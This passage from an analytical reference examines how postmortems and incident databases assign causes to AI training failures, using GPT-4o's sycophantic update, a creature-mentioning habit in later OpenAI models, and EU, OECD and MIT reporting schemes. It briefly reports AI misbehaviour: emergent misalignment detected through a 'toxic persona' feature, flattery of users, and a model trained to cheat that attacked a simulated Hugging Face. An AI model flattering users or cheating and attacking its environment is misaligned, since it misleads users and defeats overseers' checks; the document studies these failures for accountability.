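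A shared mechanism is most useful for detecting problems. In the mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, before the behavioral test found any misalignment. A developer could monitor this feature without knowing which dataset would cause the next problem. The feature is less promising as a target for repair. Adding it to GPT-4o produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so subtracting it might stop a model from suggesting bank robbery but not correct its wrong car advice.

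### Why the newest change gets the blame

If an outcome required several conditions, logic alone doesn't favor any of them as the cause. The GitHub note *root cause* quotes a 1956 book on this point. When an iron bar lengthens in a furnace, people say that the heat caused it. But the bar would not have lengthened if nobody had put it in the furnace, or if it had already been hot. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for choosing one of many conditions as the cause.

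Germund Hesslow's *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988) argues, much as Mackie did with his causal field, that which cause a person singles out depends on the comparison they have in mind. The table applies this idea to GPT-4o's flattery in late April 2025. The last two rows assume that the comparison would come out as many critics expect.

| Comparison | Cause that stands out |
|---|---|
| The March version of GPT-4o | The combined changes in the update |
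| The same update with a stronger primary reward signal | The weakness of that signal |
| The same update without the thumbs signal | The thumbs signal |
| A similar model never trained on human approval | Training on approval |

A company deciding what to withdraw will naturally ask what changed from the old version. Its customers may care more about why the company trains on approval at all. Both questions have correct answers, but neither answer identifies a single root cause.

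Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), add that people prefer causes that depart from what is normal, where "normal" can mean either usual or proper. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do, and the machine short-circuits. People tend to say that the red wire caused this, although both wires were equally necessary. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what someone could sensibly change, which here means keeping the red wire off the battery rather than moving the black one.

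Postmortems single out the newest change for the same reasons. The change is abnormal, since it was absent when the system worked, and the company can usually undo it. Coffee on the Keyboard's *Root Cause, Proximal Cause, or Least Effort to Remediate* notes that engineers handling an outage typically look for the most recent change. It adopts another writer's phrase, "least effort to remediate", as a more honest name for what they want. Dr. Dobb's' *Failure Analysis* quotes a NASA definition that also refers to control, calling the root cause the first action or omission in the chain "that could have been controlled systematically". Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, which offers some support as well.

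But scheduling can determine which change is newest. If a company adds the three changes with pushes of 0.4 one at a time, the model starts to flatter after the third, whichever that is. If the teams had shipped in a different order, investigators using the same method would have blamed a different team. The order helps identify the quickest repair but is a poor guide to how much each change contributed.

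What counts as normal also depends on the investigator. Training on users' ratings and launching without a test for sycophancy were normal at OpenAI, so a comparison with the previous month would not identify them as causes. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators may stop at a cause of "mutual convenience" and leave out whatever their organization can't or won't change. A postmortem can reduce this risk by stating its comparison, for example "Why did this update flatter more than the last one?", so that readers can see which causes the question leaves out.

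### Does a long list of causes let everyone off?

Listing every cause of a failure can let people avoid responsibility. If twelve factors contributed, each person involved can blame the other eleven. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but nobody is responsible for it or for putting it right. Some of those people may work for outside suppliers that the organization doesn't control. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its hacking tests, because an outside partner had built the environments with the open connection.

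Diffuse responsibility can also cause accidents. Leveson counts it among the factors behind the Texas City refinery explosion. A company that lists a dozen contributing factors instead of one root cause, and assigns none of them to anyone, may be recreating the conditions for the next failure.

Naming a single cause doesn't reliably put responsibility in the right place, though. Allspaw worries that it lets people easily blame whoever touched the system last. After the first cataract error, the hospital's new protocol stressed the surgeon's responsibility, and the next patient received the wrong lens because a surgeon chose it. The protocol made it clear whom to blame but didn't make the mistake less likely.

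Responsibility also doesn't have to shrink as the list of causes grows. When three changes were each needed for a failure, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum, on Chockler and Halpern's measure. If three teams each knew what the others were adding, they can't divide the blame by three. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a report on what cybersecurity could learn from aviation, prefers "contributing factors" to root causes, yet it notes that correcting any one factor might in some cases have been enough to prevent the harm. In those cases, whoever was in charge of any one factor could have prevented the harm.

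Peerally and colleagues want to keep inquiries meant for learning separate from the regulators and courts that decide fault, with clear rules for when an inquiry should refer a case to them. They reject the idea that investigating without blame means ignoring neglect or serious misconduct. Identifiable people at OpenAI decided to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' unease, and the reward signals listed in the postmortem don't change that.

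The excuse is hardest to answer when causes are redundant. With pushes of 0.6, each of the three teams can truthfully say that the model would have flattered users even without its change. Wright's test still counts every change as a cause, which at least avoids the absurd conclusion that nobody contributed. But the person who approved the combined update can't use that excuse, because without that approval none of the changes would have reached users.

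## How should an incident record list several causes?

A postmortem can describe several causes and how they combined. To compare hundreds of incidents, people have to reduce each postmortem to entries in fixed fields. These fields and their categories make up an incident taxonomy, and its design limits what the statistics can show. If it allows only one cause per incident, the statistics will show a single cause for every failure, even if it had several.

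### What current schemes can record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI systems. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed labeling each incident with the system's goals, the methods behind it and the technical causes of its failure, a scheme they call GMF (goals, methods and failures). News articles rarely explain how a system worked, so an annotator has to infer much of this. The annotator identifies the goal from the article, such as translation, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then uses those incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods, and then the likely causes. Each label includes supporting passages, a comment and a mark of "known" or "potential".

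The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page can list several technical causes for an incident, each labeled "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the failure or "potential" if it probably did. In the first 41 incidents annotated this way, annotators found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, and 51 percent of their labels of all kinds were only "potential". The most common known cause on the page, with 68 incidents, is generalization failure, meaning that a model handles unfamiliar inputs badly.

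A coder can therefore list many causes and say how sure they are of each, but has no field for whether the causes had to act together to produce the failure. Readers can filter the database by label to find incidents that list the same two causes, but the labels don't show whether both were necessary, either was enough, or one had no effect. The invented update with pushes of 0.4 and the one with pushes of 0.6 would have identical entries. A coder could explain the difference in the comments, but comments are hard to count.

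GMF also covers only technical causes, so it can't record OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Pittaras and McGregor do say that incidents usually have many kinds of causes and that they plan to add other perspectives. Using past incidents as a guide creates another risk. If early coders blamed most face recognition failures on biased data, later coders who see those labels will be more likely to choose the same one, so a common cause can become overrepresented in the database.

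Researchers at MIT used a simpler scheme in *The AI risk repository* (2024). They collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from published documents and tried to classify each by whether an AI or a human causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They classified 1,480, and another 136 contained too little information.

The AI Incident Database now applies the same three questions to actual incidents. On its *MIT* page, the counts for each question add up to 988, so each incident evidently has exactly one answer per question. The database attributes 699 incidents to AI, 281 to humans and 8 to something else.

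Under the coding scheme's definitions, the first answer should name the "main cause", which is an AI if it generates harmful content and a human if somebody chose poor training data. GPT-4o's flattery fits both descriptions, because the model wrote the replies and OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals, but the coder has to choose one. The question about timing is even less informative for training failures. Of the 988 incidents, 958 (97 percent) count as arising after deployment, largely because the public seldom hears about unreleased systems. A coder would probably put GPT-4o in this group too, although training had made the model flattering before any user saw it.

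The OECD wants countries to report AI incidents in a common format. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose 29 fields, seven of them mandatory. One mandatory field covers how the AI system was related to the incident. Reporters can select as many options as apply, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error.

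These options describe the system's part in the harm, so they don't explain why it behaved as it did. For GPT-4o, a reporter would probably choose "direct cause" and "human error", which covers developers who train a model on flawed data. Two optional checkboxes, one for the training data and one for the model, come closer to an explanation, and each has space for a short answer. No field records confidence. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. The optional field for steps that reproduce the incident could be valuable, since someone who can fill it in has probably run a test.

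The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it promise to report nine kinds of information, including the chain of events and "a root cause analysis". Despite the singular phrase, the analysis must describe both the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The code's glossary describes a source of systemic risk as a factor that can act alone or with others, but the nine kinds of information don't include how the factors combined.

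A developer that lacks some of the information has to say so in its report, which roughly amounts to writing "unknown". The initial report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, doesn't have to include the root cause analysis. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident, which counts as resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures. Developers will therefore often finish their analysis after choosing a repair, and may be tempted to call whatever they repaired the root cause.

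The Commission published a template for these reports on November 4, 2025, with fields that follow the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that one would expect such a template to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A report's stage matters when it lists causes because explanations change, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4o.

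The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine. The Commission's draft form for these, *Reporting Template* (2025), has a free-text field for possible root causes and "causative factors". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the draft guidance defines direct causation with a but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test can miss causes when each was enough on its own. If a hospital's two AI tools both miss a tumor, and either result alone would have sent the patient home, neither tool counts as a direct cause.

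Most training failures would produce no report under these rules. *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, says that the Act creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. GPT-4o's update might have led to a report under the code if it had seriously harmed somebody's mental health, but the goblins would not have led to one.

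Another scheme, which DeepMind researchers popularized in 2018, sorts AI failures into specification, robustness and assurance failures. In a specification failure, developers gave the system the wrong goal. In a robustness failure, the system coped badly with unusual conditions, and in an assurance failure, people could not monitor or control it adequately. GPT-4o's update involved at least a specification failure, because its score rewarded some flattery, and an assurance failure, because its testers had no measure of sycophancy. A coder who may choose several labels can record both, but one limited to a single label will probably record only the specification failure. In either case, the labels don't record confidence or how the failures combined.

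| Scheme | Causes per incident | Confidence | Causes that worked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Several | "Known" or "potential" | Only in comments |
| MIT's questions | One answer to each question | No | No |
| OECD framework | Several | No | Only in free text |
| EU code of practice | Several, within a root cause analysis | Only a note of missing information | Only in free text |
| Specification, robustness, assurance | One or several, depending on the form | No | No |

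### Plane crashes and death certificates

Aviation investigators have long listed several causes for an accident. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains the international rules for accident investigation, defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Investigators can list causes, contributing factors or both, without ranking them. This definition is broader than a but-for test, which counts a factor only if the accident would not have happened without it.

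The US National Transportation Safety Board also lists several factors, but it has to determine a "probable cause". When a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo in 2009, the board gave the captain's wrong response to a stall warning as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors the crew's failure to monitor airspeed and avoid nonessential conversation, the captain's ineffective management of the flight, and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icy conditions. Anyone who counts only probable causes will record this crash as pilot error and leave out the airline's procedures.

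Death certificates use a stricter version of the same arrangement. On the international form, a doctor writes the chain of conditions that led to death, from the immediate cause back to the earliest, and separately lists other conditions that contributed. Coders then apply published rules to choose one underlying cause. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause as the disease or injury that started the train of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of a fatal accident or act of violence. This definition is close to the origin sense of "root cause".

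Choosing one underlying cause per death has a large practical advantage because each death counts once and the causes add up to the number of deaths. But it understates the importance of conditions that tend to contribute to deaths rather than start the chain of events leading to them. In the United States in 2021, diabetes was the underlying cause on about 103,000 death certificates but appeared on about 399,000. Many countries therefore also publish statistics that count every condition mentioned, which add up to far more than the number of deaths. Neither diabetes count shows how many people would have lived longer without the disease.

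The same choice would affect statistics about training failures. Suppose researchers investigate ten failures involving two factors, a bad reward signal and reused model outputs. The signal alone caused four of the failures, and another four required both factors. In the remaining two, both factors were present and either would have been enough.

| Way of counting | Reward signal | Reused data |
|---|---|---|
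| One main cause, when coders favor the signal | 10 | 0 |
| One main cause, when coders favor the data | 4 | 6 |
| Every contributing cause | 10 | 6 |
| Failures prevented by removing only this factor | 8 | 4 |

If coders record one main cause per failure, the result depends on their preferences in the six failures that involved both factors. Counting every cause avoids this but overstates what each repair would achieve. A developer planning repairs needs the last row, which nobody can calculate without knowing how the causes were related. That row doesn't add up to ten, because it counts the four joint failures twice.

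### A record that includes the relations

The record described here is this reference's own proposal, and no agency or database uses it. The coder first writes down the effect and the comparison, such as "this version flatters users more than the previous one", together with the sources and their dates. Each contributing factor then has five entries:

- the stage where it entered: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the product around the model, testing, or the release decision;
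- its role: it promoted the behavior, failed to restrain it, failed to detect it, or allowed its release;
- the kind of evidence for it: an ablation, a planted cause, a before-and-after comparison, an association in data, a documented fact, or the developer's judgment;
- its relation to the other factors: needed, redundant or unknown;
- the label of every sufficient set to which it belongs.

Coders are likely to agree more often when they record the kind of evidence for each cause than when they mark causes as "known" or "potential". Two coders may disagree about whether a cause is probable, but they can usually agree on whether a developer reported retraining the model without it. Copying the supporting passage into the record, as GMF's annotators do, also makes it easier for others to check.

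The set labels allow the record to represent joint and redundant causes. The table shows the labels for three of the invented updates.

| Pushes of A, B and C | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets containing A | Sets containing B | Sets containing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | S1 = A, B and C | S1 | S1 | S1 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | S1 = A and B, S2 = A and C, S3 = B and C | S1, S2 | S1, S3 | S2, S3 |
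| 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.2 | S1 = A and B | S1 | S1 | None |

If the minimal sets are complete, they determine how the factors relate. A factor in every set is needed, one in only some sets is redundant, and one in no set is idle and should come off the list of causes. The smallest repair is the smallest group of factors that includes at least one member of every set.

Developers will rarely know every combination of causes that is enough to produce a failure, so the record needs a separate entry for how each cause relates to the failure. A company that removed A and saw the flattery stop can write "needed" for A without knowing anything about B and C. If the flattery continued, the company can't write "redundant" yet, because A may have played no part. It would first have to show that A is a necessary part of another combination that is enough to produce the flattery.

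Every failure that has occurred has at least one sufficient set of causes, because all the conditions present were together enough to produce it. That full set is of little use to readers until tests show which conditions could be removed without preventing the failure. The coder should therefore mark it as "not narrowed" until someone runs those tests.

### The entries for GPT-4o and the goblins

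The GPT-4o record needs to list two effects. Set A produced a model that flattered users more than the March version did, and set B led to the public release of that model. In this table, "unknown" means OpenAI reported no test that would settle the question.

| Factor | Stage | Role | Evidence | Relation | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Thumbs reward signal | Reinforcement learning | Promoted | Developer's judgment | Unknown | A, B |
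| 2. Memory | Unknown | Promoted | Developer's judgment | Unknown | A, B |
| 3. Fresher data | Unknown | Unknown | Developer's judgment | Unknown | A, B |
| 4. Unnamed other changes | Unknown | Unknown | Developer's judgment | Unknown | A, B |
| 5. Weakened primary reward signal | Reinforcement learning | Failed to restrain | Developer's judgment | Unknown, result of 1–4 | A, B |
| 6. No sycophancy evaluation | Testing | Failed to detect | Documented fact | Unknown | B |
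| 7. A/B test without suitable measures | Testing | Failed to detect | Documented fact | Unknown | B |
| 8. Launch despite testers' doubts | Release decision | Allowed release | Documented fact | Needed | B |

Neither set is narrowed. Restoring the previous version was one informative test of set A, because OpenAI described the restored model's responses as more balanced. This shows that the update as a whole was needed for the increase in flattery, but not which parts of it were needed.

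No experiment is needed to show that the launch decision is a necessary part of set B, because users could not have received an update that OpenAI had withheld. It is less clear that the missing evaluation was necessary. Before this incident, OpenAI used its evaluations of behavior such as deception and hallucination more to track overall progress than to block launches. It might have released the update despite a bad sycophancy score, as it did despite the testers' doubts. Documentation can establish that a test was missing, but not what the company would have done with its result.

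The goblin record covers a longer period. The causes in its set A made OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.1 onward, mention creatures unusually often, and those in its set B caused the behavior to reach users of GPT-5.5.

| Factor | Stage | Role | Evidence | Relation | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nerdy reward signal | Reinforcement learning | Promoted | Association: scores in an audit of training responses | Unknown | A, B |
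| 2. Nerdy system prompt | Reinforcement learning and product | Promoted | Before-and-after comparison | Needed for most of GPT-5.4's mentions, otherwise unknown | A, B |
| 3. Creature words in reused responses | Supervised fine-tuning | Promoted | Association: search of GPT-5.5's data | Unknown | A, B |
| 4. Evaluations that did not reveal the habit | Testing | Failed to detect | Documented fact | Unknown | A |
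| 5. Release of GPT-5.5 after staff had noticed the habit | Release decision | Allowed release | Documented fact | Needed | B |

The fourth row comes from OpenAI's remark that the habit crept in subtly, unlike bugs that sharply lower an evaluation score and can be traced to a specific change. The row belongs in set A because an earlier warning might have kept GPT-5.1's habit out of its successors' training, but not in set B, because OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex.

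The first row is marked "unknown" because OpenAI reported no run that separated the signal from the reused data, though some coders would object that OpenAI called its finding "the root cause". The record still shows that the evidence for the Nerdy signal as a cause is stronger than the evidence for the thumbs signal, because it comes from a comparison of scored responses rather than the developer's judgment.

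The table deliberately omits the goblins' spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. That spread is how the effect of the cause in the first row reached other conversations, so a separate row would count the same cause twice. A full record should include whatever first led the models to mention creatures occasionally, though nearly every entry in that row would be unknown.

Other cases would have fewer unknowns. Anthropic deleted lines from Claude Code's system prompt and found one whose removal restored a score. The record could mark that line as "needed" for the drop on that evaluation and cite the ablation as evidence. Anthropic also trained a model to cheat, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face when production models didn't. The record could list that training as a planted cause that was needed in that simulation.

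### What the record would cost

Two coders would often fill in the table differently. The table for GPT-4o has 32 entries, not counting the sets. If the coders had a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each entry, independent of the other entries, their tables would match completely about 3 percent of the time. They might also disagree about what to list. The A/B test failed to detect the flattery, but OpenAI also decided to launch because of its favorable result, so a careful coder could give the test the role "allowed release" as well.

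A simpler scheme can look more reliable than it is. In the MIT categories, 97 percent of incidents arise after deployment. Two coders who assigned the timing at random, in the same proportions as the database, would agree 94 percent of the time. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If coders agreed on 97 percent of incidents, kappa would be about 0.5 for timing but 0.93 for the AI-or-human question, where chance alone would produce agreement 58 percent of the time. Anyone testing the proposed record should have two people code the same postmortems separately and publish kappa for each field. Pittaras and McGregor leave minimum levels of agreement between GMF's annotators to later versions of their data.

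The relation field may be one of the more reliable ones, because the coder has to write "unknown" unless the developer reported a test or the answer follows from logic. The role field is probably harder to code. As a rule of thumb, a factor promotes a behavior if strengthening the factor makes the behavior more common, and fails to restrain it if strengthening the factor would make the behavior rarer. This rule distinguishes the thumbs signal from the primary signal, but it doesn't help with memory, which OpenAI found had an effect only in some cases.

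The AI Incident Database's policy for accepting new taxonomies, *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), calls for definitions clear enough to settle disputes, a manageable number of categories, and descriptions that don't blame the parties involved. It also favors schemes that have passed peer review and that people have already applied to the relevant incidents. The proposal has two worked examples and no peer review, so it would need more review and testing to meet these standards.

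Researchers can reduce double counting by counting incidents rather than rows. OpenAI grouped an unknown number of changes under "others", while another company might list ten small changes separately and appear to have ten causes. A count such as "reward signals contributed to 12 of 40 failures" doesn't depend on how finely anyone divided the changes. The percentages for different factors will still add up to more than 100, and whoever publishes them should say so. Researchers also need to decide what counts as one incident. The three changes to Claude Code that users experienced as a single decline would need three records, but the EU's code allows developers to put several similar incidents into one report.

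The biggest limit is that outsiders can only code what developers disclose. A coder working from OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o would have entered one factor, too much attention to short-term feedback. Working from the second post, three days later, the coder would have entered eight. A company that published nothing would have no causes listed, so ranking developers by number of causes would punish openness. Comparisons are safer between records based on the same kind of source, which is why the record includes sources and dates. The EU's code should give officials more detail than the public, since developers send their incident reports to the authorities and don't have to publish them.

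Developers could also write "unknown" forever without penalty. Ten of the 13 factors in the two tables have a relation that is entirely unknown. The tables are still useful, mainly because each blank corresponds to an experiment. For the goblins, the most useful missing experiment is to train a model with the reused responses but without the Nerdy reward. A regulator could ask for the reason behind each "unknown", such as a run being too expensive or the data being lost. The EU's code requires developers to update their reports on unresolved incidents at least every four weeks, so the regulator could ask at each update.

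People who use a database will still want one cause per incident, so that they can sort the incidents and chart them without counting any twice. Even the OECD's framework, where reporters can choose several links, defines a direct cause as the "primary reason" for an incident and a contributing factor as secondary. If the proposed record had a field for the primary cause, coders would probably fill it in first and take less care over the rest, and journalists would quote little else.

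Incident records could follow the practice for death certificates, where coders choose the underlying cause by a published rule and keep the other conditions in the data. For training failures, the rule could be to record whatever the developer changed to stop the behavior, labeled "main repair" so that readers don't mistake it for the only cause. For GPT-4o, the entry would be the withdrawal of the whole update. The goblin entry would list two repairs, because OpenAI both removed the reward signal and filtered the data.
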